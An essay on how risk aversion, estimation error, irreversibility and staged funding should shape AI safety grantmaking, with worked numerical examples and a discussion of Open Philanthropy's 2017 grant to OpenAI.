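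Either kind of aversion can also give a funder reason to spread its money. Suppose each $100 given to a charity does 2 units of good if the charity's approach works and 1 if it doesn't, with equal chances. A risk-neutral donor with $200 expects 3 units however the money is divided. For a risk-averse donor with r(p) = p², giving it all to one charity is worth 2.5. Splitting it between two charities is worth 2.63 if their chances are independent, and 3 if one approach works exactly when the other fails. An ambiguity-averse donor has the strongest reason to split when the charities rely on opposing models, so that a pessimistic estimate for one implies an optimistic estimate for the other.

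But a donor who cares about the world's outcomes should aim to diversify the whole field's spending, and their own gifts matter only as part of that total. Buchak points out that if everyone else already gives to one charity, a risk-averse donor should give the whole $200 to the other. Tarsney's result also implies that if the background uncertainty is wide enough, even a cautious donor should choose the option with the higher expected value.

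### The case against difference-making aversion

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that being risk-averse about the difference one makes conflicts with wanting the world to go well. In their example, a donor who does nothing leaves a world worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Grant A adds 10 either way. Grant B adds nothing on heads and, say, 22 on tails.

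| | World on heads | World on tails | Difference the donor makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | None |
| Grant A | 20 | 10 | 10 for certain |
| Grant B | 10 | 22 | 0 or 22 |

The world is equally likely to be worth 10 or 20 with A, and 10 or 22 with B, so B stochastically dominates A. A donor who applies r(p) = p² to the difference they make values A at 10 and B at 0.25 × 22 = 5.5, and so picks A. This donor gives up a better prospect for the world to be sure of having contributed.

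The problem gets worse when several donors reason this way. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but also does a small harm, which we can set at half a life. Each risky project has an even chance of saving four lives or none, and exactly one of the two will succeed. With r(p) = p², each donor values the safe project at 1.5 lives and the risky one at 1, so both choose their safe projects and together do as much good as saving 3 lives. If both had chosen their risky projects, they would have saved four lives for certain.

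Funders who back rival research programmes are in a similar position if they can expect one programme to succeed but don't know which. Each is tempted to switch to something modest and reliable, even though the field as a whole would run little risk if they all kept backing their programmes.

Greaves and colleagues claim that difference-making preferences are not purely benevolent, though they do not call them wrong and they discuss whether a wish for a meaningful life could make sense of them. Their claim seems right, and it is a serious objection to having such preferences if you are a foundation whose stated purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. A foundation may have practical reasons to want visible results, such as learning which grants work or keeping its donors' trust. But a risk-neutral funder can count those reasons too, because they concern further good that the results would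 do.

### Would a risk-averse funder want humanity to end?

Outcome risk aversion avoids these objections, but the survival example above oversimplified it by treating survival as a single good outcome. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers what follows if survival might also be terrible.

Pettigrew illustrated the argument with a model of four possible futures. Humanity might flourish for a billion years (a chance of one in 100,000), suffer for a billion years under a cruel oligarchy (one in 10 million), or go extinct within a century (one in 100). The remaining possibility is a middling future. The miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good. Preventing extinction raises the probability of both by the same proportion, and since the happy future is a hundred times likelier, expected value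 clearly favours prevention.

Pettigrew then applied the risk function r(p) = p^1.5. This level of risk aversion is not extreme: someone who has it finds a 50% chance of saving 100 people about as good as saving 35 for certain. The happy future gets a weight of (10⁻⁵)^1.5, or about 3 in 100 million. The miserable future ranks last, so its weight is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1.5, or about 15 in 100 million. It therefore counts almost five times as much as the happy future, although it is a hundred times less likely. A utilitarian with this risk function would rank hastening extinction above doing nothing, and doing nothing above preventing extinction.

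A risk-neutral donor might think this doesn't apply to them. Pettigrew replies with a story about eight roped climbers. The leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a pitch on which a fall would badly injure everyone. Three of the eight would rather turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should. Pettigrew takes this to show that when our choices might harm others, we should adopt their attitudes to risk and give the cautious ones extra weight. According to Mogensen, one of Greaves's co-authors, Buchak has similarly argued for a high degree of caution by default, especially where the largest effects fall on future people. On these views, even a risk-neutral donor would have to reason like a cautious one, because most people are risk-averse.

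Pettigrew presents the conclusion as a reason to think harder about the place of risk in ethics, not as a recommendation to act on. The conclusion also depends on numbers that nobody can know. If the miserable future had a chance of one in 50 million, prevention would again be the better choice under the same risk function. Pettigrew calculates that this would also be true if art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable without making the miserable one worse.

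Kowalczyk and Venkatesh dispute the rest of the argument. They think the example of the climbers shows only that it is wrong to expose people to serious harm without their consent. We don't blame someone who gives a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even though the friend may well be risk-averse.

They also argue that we cannot defer to future people's attitudes when our choices determine what those attitudes will be. Suppose a couple's child will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life wherever they live. A child raised in the suburbs would grow up timid, while a different child, raised in the city, would grow up bold. If the parents judge each life by that child's own attitude to risk, they should choose the city, because a bold person rates the gamble more highly. They should do so even if both the happy life and the unhappy life would be slightly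 worse there.

Their last objection holds even for a very cautious utilitarian. Lasting totalitarianism, war and factory farming could all make a long future miserable, and one can work against them directly. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to replace a given chance of a miserable future with the same chance of a good future than with the same chance of extinction. Wars and other catastrophes that might end humanity would also make misery more likely if people survived them. This objection seems decisive against the practical conclusion. An outcome-averse funder should still care a great deal about how well the future would go, and may prefer work against permanent tyranny to work that only keeps humanity alive.

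Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find an oddity in Buchak's theory. Suppose that every civilization has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia, worth 100, and otherwise becomes a dystopia, worth −100. With r(p) = p², this gamble is worth −2 per planet, so a cautious utilitarian would prefer an empty planet, worth 0. Humanity could end now and let civilization arise on one other planet. Or it could wait, with an even chance of learning how to stop civilization from arising there. Waiting only adds an option that this person would want to use, but under the theory waiting is worth −15.5 and ending now is worth −2. This is because the possibility of an empty planet leaves utopia with only a 35% chance, which squaring reduces to about 12%.

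For related reasons, the theory can recommend turning down free information. Buchak defends this by arguing that information can mislead, but that defence does not apply to a new ability that one is free not to use. Funders use early findings to decide what to fund next, so a theory on which an extra option can be a loss is awkward for them to follow.

### A comparison of causes

In *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), a report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, Laura Duffy quantified several of these attitudes. She simulated the cost-effectiveness of projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk, then reweighted the results. In one model, she applied Buchak's theory to the state of the world. In another, she applied it to the difference the donor's money makes, counting an existential-risk project as a success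 only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. In a further model, she gave credit for lowering the probability of catastrophe and added ambiguity aversion about the size of the change.

Duffy considered two kinds of existential-risk project and varied how long their benefits would last. The risky kind had a larger expected effect but was less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. The scores below, which include revisions from November 2023, are powers of ten per $1,000. A risk-neutral score of 3.1 means the equivalent of about 1,300 years of healthy human life, and a negative score means harm. The units differ between columns, so scores can be compared only within a column.

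| Project | Risk-neutral | Averse to making no difference | Averse to ambiguity about the change in risk | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to the worst outcomes and to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project, 10,000–100,000 years | 5.0 | −5.3 | −5.1 | 4.3 | −4.2 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, 10,000–100,000 years | 4.6 | −3.8 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Risky existential-risk project, 100–1,000 years | 3.2 | −3.3 | −3.1 | 2.3 | −2.2 |
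| Conservative existential-risk project, 100–1,000 years | 2.8 | −1.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The long-lasting existential-risk projects rank first for a risk-neutral donor and for one who is averse to the worst outcomes. For a donor averse to making no difference, all four existential-risk projects become worse than doing nothing, and the hen campaigns rank first. Even slight aversion of this kind is enough. A risk-neutral donor would give up the certainty of saving 10 people for a 1% chance of saving 1,000. In Duffy's model, a donor who would insist on a 3% chance should fund none of the four projects. The function r(p) = p² represents much stronger aversion, since a donor who followed it would require a 10% chance.

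In both columns that include ambiguity aversion, the conservative project scores highest if its benefits last, while the risky one scores below zero. Much of this comes from the chance of backfiring, since a project that could only help or do nothing would never score below zero. Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in a companion report that counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. Two of its hypothetical $100 million projects differed only in the chance that any effect they had would be good, 90% for one and 55% for the other. For a risk-neutral funder, they produced the equivalent of 374 and 200 years of healthy life per $1,000, compared with 19 for the Against Malaria Foundation. With slight aversion to making no difference or doing harm, the first project's value stayed positive but the second's became negative.

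Duffy says that many inputs are guesses. The animal results also depend on Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much hens can suffer. The figures are poor evidence of what any real project achieves, but they do show where the disagreement lies. Much of it depends on what counts as making a difference. Almost every grant fails if the funder must personally avert the catastrophe. But if lowering its probability is enough, a reliable project always makes a difference, so a donor who is averse to making no difference has no reason to avoid it.

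### Counting expected deaths

Most of these examples concern grants that might prevent a catastrophe. The physicist Adrian Kent considered what chance of causing one would be small enough to accept. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he examined the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people had feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called the bound "safe and stringent".

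Kent multiplied the bound by the world's population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, so Kent concluded that the bound was not reassuring by itself. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". The figure of 120 is an upper limit, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent did not dispute the separate theoretical arguments that strangelets could not form.

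Kent treats expected deaths as a minimum measure that understates what is at stake. British rules on nuclear waste capped the risk of killing about five people at one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to everyone alive gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Kent then included future generations. If ten billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, and each lives 100 years, the total is 10¹⁷ lives, which lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year.

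Kent adds that society should be risk-averse about large losses, and so should treat a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people. This risk aversion is an assumption Kent takes from standard risk analysis, and a risk-neutral funder rejects it. But lowering the acceptable risk from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² doesn't require risk aversion, because it comes only from counting future lives. A risk-neutral funder who values future people therefore already has most of Kent's reason for such a strict limit.

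Limits this low are hard to apply consistently. Kent concedes that the collider's research might lead to a discovery that saves vast numbers of people, and that the chance of this may be small but is not necessarily small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. The research might also lead to some other unforeseen large-scale harm. Once we count chances this small, the answer depends on which remote possibilities we happen to think of.

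### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Duffy illustrates the general worry with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option has the higher expected value, at 12 lives against 9.9. A one-in-100-billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion people also has an expected value of 12 lives, but many people who would accept the 1% chance would balk at this one.

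Risk weighting makes such gambles less attractive but does not rule them out. With r(p) = p², a one-in-100-billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion people is worth about a ten-billionth of a life. The same chance of saving more than 10²³ people would still beat saving 10 for certain, and Bostrom's estimate of the lives the future might hold is far larger than that. A funder could rule out these gambles by using a risk function that is zero for probabilities below some cut-off.

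It is hard to decide which chance to compare with the cut-off. Suppose that $5 billion of work on AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. By simple proportion, a $37,000 grant, the average size at the Long-Term Future Fund, has about a one-in-14-million chance of preventing extinction. A funder who ignored chances below one in a million would repeat Rio and Renzo's mistake by refusing this grant and every other of that size, though 135,000 of them would together achieve the whole percentage point. Greaves and colleagues note that in such cases the chance that one donor prevents extinction is tiny, but extinction itself may be quite likely.

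An outcome-averse funder does not discount the grant. If the probability of survival is 80%, even a tiny increase in it is worth 1.6 times its risk-neutral value. The worry about tiny chances is more serious when the catastrophe itself is very improbable, as with strangelets, or when someone has made up the probability. Nobody can tell a one-in-100-billion chance from a one-in-10-trillion chance, yet the expected value is 100 times higher with the first.

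## How should the possible gain and the possible harm change what a funder accepts?

Many grants that could do a lot of good could also do harm. A risk-neutral funder needs no special rule for them, because expected value already subtracts the harm. For a grant that will help, do harm or change nothing:

expected impact = (chance of helping × gain) − (chance of harming × harm)

The grant breaks even when the two products are equal, which happens when

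harm ÷ gain = chance of helping ÷ chance of harming

If a grant is three times as likely to help as to harm, its expected impact is positive as long as the harm is less than three times the gain.

The chance of harm a funder can accept depends on its funding bar, which is the net expected good it requires for the money it spends. Suppose a campaign has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of good and some chance of doing 100 units of harm. If the bar is 10 units for the campaign's cost, the funder can accept up to a 20% chance of harm. If the bar is 5 units, it can accept up to 25%. It should never accept more than 30%, even if the campaign costs nothing. A lower bar therefore lets the funder accept somewhat more risk of harm, even though it still gives a unit of harm the same weight as a unit of good.

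### Two grants with the same expected value

Grant A has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing. Grant B has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of good, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and otherwise does nothing. Both are worth 10 units in expectation, so a risk-neutral funder has no reason to prefer A.

| Assumption | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| The estimates are right | 10 | 10 |
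| Losses count double | 10 | −10 |
| B's chance of harm is 25% | 10 | 5 |
| B's chance of harm is 15% | 10 | 15 |
| Each grant's chance of success is five points lower | 5 | 5 |

Counting losses double is a form of difference-making risk aversion, which Greaves and colleagues argue is not purely benevolent. If a backlash really would do twice as much damage as a success would do good, the funder should enter the harm as 200 units and count it once.

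A risk-neutral funder should treat B more strictly than A only if its mistakes tend to make grants like B look better than they are, or if the formula has left something out. In the third row, B loses half its value if the funder has underestimated its chance of harm by five percentage points, while A has no chance of harm to misjudge. But if the funder has overestimated B's chance of harm by the same amount, B is worth 15. If the two errors are equally likely, B's expected value is still 10.

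### The optimizer's curse

Funders choose the grants with the highest estimated value, and those are often the ones they have overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst's estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of one unit. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 units. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2 units.

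The curse is worst when some estimates are much less reliable than others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects whose true effects varied with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The estimation errors had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half the projects, called "grounded", and 200 lives for the other half, called "speculative". The two groups were equally good on average, but a speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Funding the grounded project with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the project with the highest estimate overall.

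The remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior, which is what the funder would have expected of such a project before studying it:

corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior

w = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation, the weight w on a project's estimate is 0.8 for a grounded project and 0.2 for a speculative one. With a prior of zero, a speculative project needs an estimate four times as high as a grounded project's to rank equally. With this correction, the simulated funder picked the better of the two groups' leading projects about 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

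We can apply the same correction to grants A and B. Suppose the true values of such grants have a standard deviation of 10 units around an average of zero. The funder's errors have a standard deviation of 5 units for A and 10 for B, because B also requires a judgement about harm. A's corrected value is 8 units and B's is 5. Even a risk-neutral funder therefore has a reason to prefer A, because 5 is a better estimate of B's expected value than the original 10.

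However, this is a discount for uncertainty, and an equally speculative project that couldn't hurt anyone would get the same one. The discount also can't make a promising grant look harmful unless the prior is negative. B's corrected value would fall below zero only if the funder thought that projects like B did more than 10 units of harm on average. The correction shrinks estimates of harm too. With the same weight and a prior of zero, a project estimated to be 20 units worse than nothing is probably only about 10 units worse.

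Funders can't look up the two spreads, because they see estimates and rarely learn the true effects. If several estimates share the same mistake, the curse is weaker and the formula corrects too much. GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, relies on close scrutiny instead of the formula, partly for such reasons. It still makes some large adjustments. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of one deworming treatment by 0.13 because almost all the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal warns that a further correction would count the same problem twice. He also doubts that scrutiny is enough, because some projects can remain more uncertain than others even after equally careful study. The problem seems worse for AI safety funders, who have less evidence and rely more on judgement.

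### Harm that cannot be undone

Suppose grant B pays for a political campaign and any backlash would be permanent. A funder who must decide now can choose between 10 expected units and nothing. If the funder could first learn how the campaign would turn out, it would pay only in the 30% of cases where the campaign succeeds, and could expect 30 units. Economists call the extra 20 units quasi-option value, the value of being able to learn before making an irreversible choice.

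Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in 1974 for decisions about developing natural land. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this value does not depend on risk aversion and is never negative, because someone who learns more can still make the choice they would have made anyway. So a funder who waits is still maximizing expected value, with waiting as one of the options. Irreversibility matters because it prevents the funder from learning by trying. If the funder could stop the campaign at the first sign of a backlash and repair all but 20 units of the harm, it could start at once with an expected value of 26 units.

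Waiting is less attractive when information is incomplete and delay reduces the possible gain. If a year of research would identify only half of the cases in which the campaign would backfire, waiting is worth 20 units before subtracting any loss from the delay. That is twice the value of funding the campaign now, but the advantage disappears if the delay reduces the possible gain by a third.

Delay can also do permanent damage. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate change, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. A funder can also miss the chance to make a grant by deciding too slowly. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and founded a new organisation with Coefficient's seed money. Both had other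 offers, and Brewer thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had decided more slowly.

*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an essay on strategy for the effective altruism movement, also concludes that keeping options open matters little if the best opportunities are fleeting or there is no way to learn more. It lists risk aversion only as a secondary reason to avoid irreversible choices. Even where waiting helps, the benefit may be small. The OECD chapter cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

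### Damage to other people's work

A funder may also have measured the harm too narrowly. Suppose the 100 units of harm in grant B cover only the defeat of the bill that the campaign supports. If the backlash would also do 15 units of harm to each of four other groups, because legislators stop meeting anyone who works on AI safety, the total harm is 160 units. B's expected value is then (0.30 × 100) − (0.20 × 160) = −2. Even a risk-neutral funder would count this extra harm if it cares about more than its own grantees' results.

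80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* describes several ways a project can harm others. A failed project can hurt the reputation of its whole field. A project can also draw staff and money away from work that would have done more good, or discourage a more capable group from starting something similar. An early project can commit a field to a poor strategy that later groups struggle to change. These risks are greatest in new fields where success is hard to measure and experts disagree. 80,000 Hours suggests that policy and strategy for transformative AI may be the riskiest area it recommends.

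Some of this damage can come from grants that look harmless. If grant A's staff would otherwise have done 15 expected units of good elsewhere, moving them to A makes the world worse by 5 units in expectation, even though A itself cannot backfire. A funder who penalises only visibly controversial projects will miss this kind of harm.

Good effects on other projects also count. If the campaign's success makes legislators more receptive and adds 10 units to the work of each of the four other groups, the gain rises to 140 units. B is then worth (0.30 × 140) − (0.20 × 160) = 10 units again. Effects on other projects justify a stricter view of B only if the harmful effects outweigh the helpful ones.

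### Harm that is harder to foresee than benefit

There are good reasons to expect more underestimates of harm than overestimates, so the errors probably won't cancel out. Applicants mostly make the case for a project's benefits. Richards, Chiu and Nicholls (2023), in *Gold dust for innovation*, argue that people find it hard to look for their own negative effects, which challenge their good intentions and could spoil the message they want to give funders. The MacArthur Foundation's *Risks Worth Taking*, which draws on hundreds of proposals for a grant competition, observes that applicants never know how a funder will receive a frank discussion of risks. This gives them a reason to say little about risks.

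Harm can stay hidden even after the grant. An organisation can count the people it trained but not the better projects that its existence prevented. 80,000 Hours thinks that people tend to overestimate the value of growing an organisation because the benefits are usually more tangible than the costs.

A funder cannot tell from these arguments how large the correction should be, because they are not based on measurements. If B's true chance of harm is 25% higher than estimated, B is worth 5 units, and if it is 50% higher, B is worth nothing. Funders can also miss benefits, especially from research that has unexpected uses. A funder should therefore raise its estimate of harm most where applicants have the strongest reasons to understate it and there are few past projects for comparison.

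A funder who raises their estimate of the chance of harm can look risk-averse. A risk-neutral funder who believes that B has a 40% chance of harm values it at −10, the same as a funder who counts losses double. A risk-neutral funder who puts the chance at 25% and the harm, including damage to other groups, at 160 units also values it at −10. But if similar campaigns turn out to backfire only 10% of the time, a funder who had raised their estimate should lower it, while one who counts losses double will still double them. A funder who makes all these corrections and also doubles the losses may be penalising the same danger twice.

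80,000 Hours recommends a simpler rule: if one option might have a big negative impact and the others won't, drop it and choose the most promising of the rest. It argues, in part, that judging whether large benefits outweigh large harms depends on getting the details right, and the estimate is probably wrong. The rule is sensible for a close call such as A against B, but harder to defend when the riskier grant has a much higher expected value. A grant with a 50% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm has an expected value of 40 units. A funder who drops it in favour of A gives up 30 units, and would be right to do so only if the true chance of harm were above 40%. 80,000 Hours accepts that the options with the most upside often have the biggest downsides too, and that people then have to weigh the two more carefully.

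### A narrow project and a broad campaign

The cautious commenter in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* preferred precise work on safety standards to loud, ill-informed campaigns. Suppose a project to write a standard for testing AI models has a 20% chance of doing 60 units of good and a 2% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 10 units, the same as that of grant B, the campaign. If the true chance of harm is 1.5 times the estimate for both, the standard's expected value falls to 9 units and the campaign's falls to zero.

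The funder can also estimate the standard's effects more reliably than the campaign's. It can read a draft of the standard, ask engineers whether companies could follow it and check whether it was finished. For the campaign, the funder has to predict what the campaigners will decide months later, in circumstances that neither of them has seen. The estimate for the campaign therefore needs a larger discount to correct for the optimizer's curse.

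But a broad grant also lets capable campaigners change their plans, for example by dropping a slogan that annoys legislators or taking advantage of an unexpected hearing. A narrow grant might prevent this. Funders who support a broad campaign are betting mainly on the judgement of the people running it. If they trust that judgement, the breadth of the plan may raise the expected value. If they don't, they can narrow the plan or pay for it in stages.

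### Conditions and staged payments

Venture capitalists routinely invest in stages so that they can stop if early results are poor. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, imagine a startup that needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of becoming worth $1 billion. Its expected value is $10 million, so it isn't worth funding outright. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of good news, which would raise the chance of success to 10%, and that bad news would mean certain failure. After good news, the startup's expected value would be $100 million, for an expected profit of $89 million. Since the chance of good news is 10%, the experiment is worth up to $8.9 million.

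A funder can limit harm as well as waste by funding a project in stages. Suppose the campaign in grant B starts with a pilot in one state, which does no good by itself. The pilot reveals three-quarters of the cases in which the full campaign would backfire, and in those cases it does 10 units of harm before the funder stops it. It also leads the funder to stop the campaign in a tenth of the cases in which the campaign would have succeeded.

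| | All at once | With a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 30 | 27 |
| Expected harm | 20 | 6.5 |
| Expected impact | 10 | 20.5 |

The pilot keeps 90% of the gain and removes about two-thirds of the harm. It could also justify a riskier campaign. If the chance of harm were 30%, the full grant would be worth nothing, but the staged grant would still be worth about 17 units. This gives a risk-neutral funder a reason to accept more initial risk when it can stop early.

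Funding in stages helps much less when the harm comes all at once. A group that publishes dangerous information or gives legislators a terrible first impression may do the full damage during the pilot. If every backlash did 100 units of harm at that point, the staged grant would be worth 7 units, less than funding the whole campaign. Conditions that apply before the group acts, such as requiring experts to review a report before publication, would be more useful. Funders can also restrict the money to the safer part of a plan or, as 80,000 Hours notes, fund the same team for a different project.

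Some evidence suggests that funders know too little at the start to rely on their first judgement. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report that at one successful venture capital firm, partners' initial scores for startups had a correlation of only 0.1 with the startups' eventual performance. The scores covered only startups in which the firm had invested, so they provide little evidence of its ability to reject bad ones.

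*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) studies ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds energy research and whose staff can extend, shrink or end projects. Staff changed projects often, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects they shortened or cut produced fewer short-term research outputs than others that ended up a similar size. This could be because staff picked out weak projects, but the cuts themselves may also have reduced output. The agency was mainly managing the risk of wasted money, so the study is only indirect evidence about preventing harm.

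Staging creates a risk that the next round of money will be gone even if a project does well. If the campaign had only an 80% chance of receiving its second payment after a good pilot, the staged grant would be worth 16 units. If that chance were below about 52%, the grant would be worth less than funding everything at once. A funder can remove this risk by paying more at the start, but then gives up the chance to stop.

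Some founders will also avoid a funder known for ending projects early. Funders who promise to tolerate early failure may attract those founders, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that such funders then choose less radical projects, because they can no longer stop funding a risky project when it goes badly. Funding in stages can also shift money towards work that shows results quickly. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that as venture capitalists made more small, easily abandoned investments, complex technologies with expensive and uninformative early tests received a smaller share. In AI safety, milestones could similarly favour a training course over a difficult theoretical project that produces no results for three years.

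Reports and conditions take up grantees' time too. IVAR's *Risk why it matters* (2025), from a British charity research institute, argues that funders' practices make charities less resilient and harder to staff, which adds to the risks that worried the funders. Milestones also take up the time of grantmakers, who are already in short supply. Milestones are easiest to justify for a grant like B, where stopping early prevents harm. A grant like A can only succeed or do nothing, so stopping it early frees money for use elsewhere but doesn't prevent harm.

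## Can a funder tell whether a grant will help or harm?

The comparison of grants A and B assumed that the funder could estimate the probability of harm. In AI safety, even grantmakers disagree about that probability, because almost any project could plausibly raise the risk it is meant to lower.

### How safety work can backfire

Safety research can make AI more useful and so speed up its development. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers used it to make models do what people asked, but critics say it also turned language models into products people would pay for, which brought in investment and left less time to make stronger systems safe. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, notes that people now have the same worry about research on models'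 inner workings and tests of what models can do.

Even a small speed-up in AI can do a lot of harm, because everyone else who works on safety loses that much time. Suppose a project does five researcher-years of useful work but brings dangerous AI forward by a week. If 1,000 other people do equally useful safety work, they lose 1,000 weeks in total, or about 19 years. The project does more good than harm only if it brings dangerous AI forward by less than about two days.

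One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, who also worked for an organisation that tests AI models, thought such side effects were usually small. The manager guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that advances it by accident. Most of the safety community's advances in AI came from people who had set out to make them, with some of the work on RLHF the one exception. If that is right, funders should worry less about grants for safety research and more about grants that help people start or join AI companies. Schmied writes that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

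Political work can turn people against its own aims. In episode #226 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky contrasted global health, where nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, with AI, where some coalition wants the opposite of whatever someone tries to do. If voters come to associate a testing law with one party, legislators from the other party may reject a bill they would otherwise have accepted.

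Safety work can also reassure people too much. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the company is worried enough to add safeguards that would prevent three-quarters of possible disasters. The remaining risk is 2.5%. A funder then pays for a test that catches half of dangerous models. The company shelves any model that fails, but drops the safeguards for any model that passes. The chance that the model is dangerous and passes is 5%, so the test has doubled the risk. If the company had never planned any safeguards, the same test would have halved the risk, from 10% to 5%. A funder could know exactly how accurate the test was and still be wrong about whether the grant would help or harm, because that depends on what the company does with the result.

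Other projects may concentrate power. A law that lets only a few licensed companies build powerful AI leaves fewer places where a system could escape control, but it gives those companies, and the government that licenses them, more power over everyone else. Methods for controlling AI would also help a dictator. If a policy lowers the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points and raises the chance of a human dictatorship by one, it does more harm than good if the dictatorship would be more than twice as bad as the takeover. Karnofsky thinks a human ruler might be more likely than an AI to inflict suffering deliberately. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, considered both dangers real and did not know how to reconcile them.

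A project can discourage later work even if its idea is sound. If a researcher explains a good approach confusingly or treats colleagues badly, others may avoid the approach for years. Karnofsky thinks that even alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could do tremendous harm by drawing people away from a method that would have worked.

Schmied adds that attempts to control AI systems could make later systems hostile, or could wrong them if they turn out to have moral standing. In the comments, titotal suggested that warnings of doom might lead someone to violence. Unplanned effects can also be good. When Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, people told him this made no sense for anyone who understood AI, and he now thinks GiveWell's success did a lot for AI safety. A funder can use a list of possible harms to decide what to check,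 but not to work out the probability that a particular grant will do more harm than good.

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) justified the grant more by the partnership it would create than by the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no equity.

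Open Philanthropy reasoned that AI would matter most as a cause if transformative systems arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also hoped to learn about the field and to make safety research a more respectable career. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, and thought that wide distribution might either reduce or increase the risks.

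Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the company's gain was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. It did not discuss in its write-up whether the grant might speed up AI, which has since become the main criticism of the grant.

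In a later forum discussion, a commenter who wrote as one of those involved in the grant had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, and saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round and created its for-profit company sooner, or that its other donors would have given more. The commenter hoped that taking part had slowed AI down.

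A critic in the same discussion compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. A laboratory with no other money would then have a 26% chance of a breakthrough with $30 million. The same sum would add about 9.5 percentage points to the chance of a laboratory that already had $100 million, and almost nothing to that of one with $1 billion. OpenAI's first backers had promised up to $1 billion, but it is unclear how much of that OpenAI could have used.

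Some defenders think this may have been the best grant Open Philanthropy ever made. One argued that making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be well worth making the race 0.001% faster, though they thought the true speed-up was much larger. They guessed that people from the effective altruism movement who worked at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, and that the grant money mattered little by comparison. If so, the grant's effect depends largely on whether it encouraged those people to join, which is much harder to trace than the $30 million.

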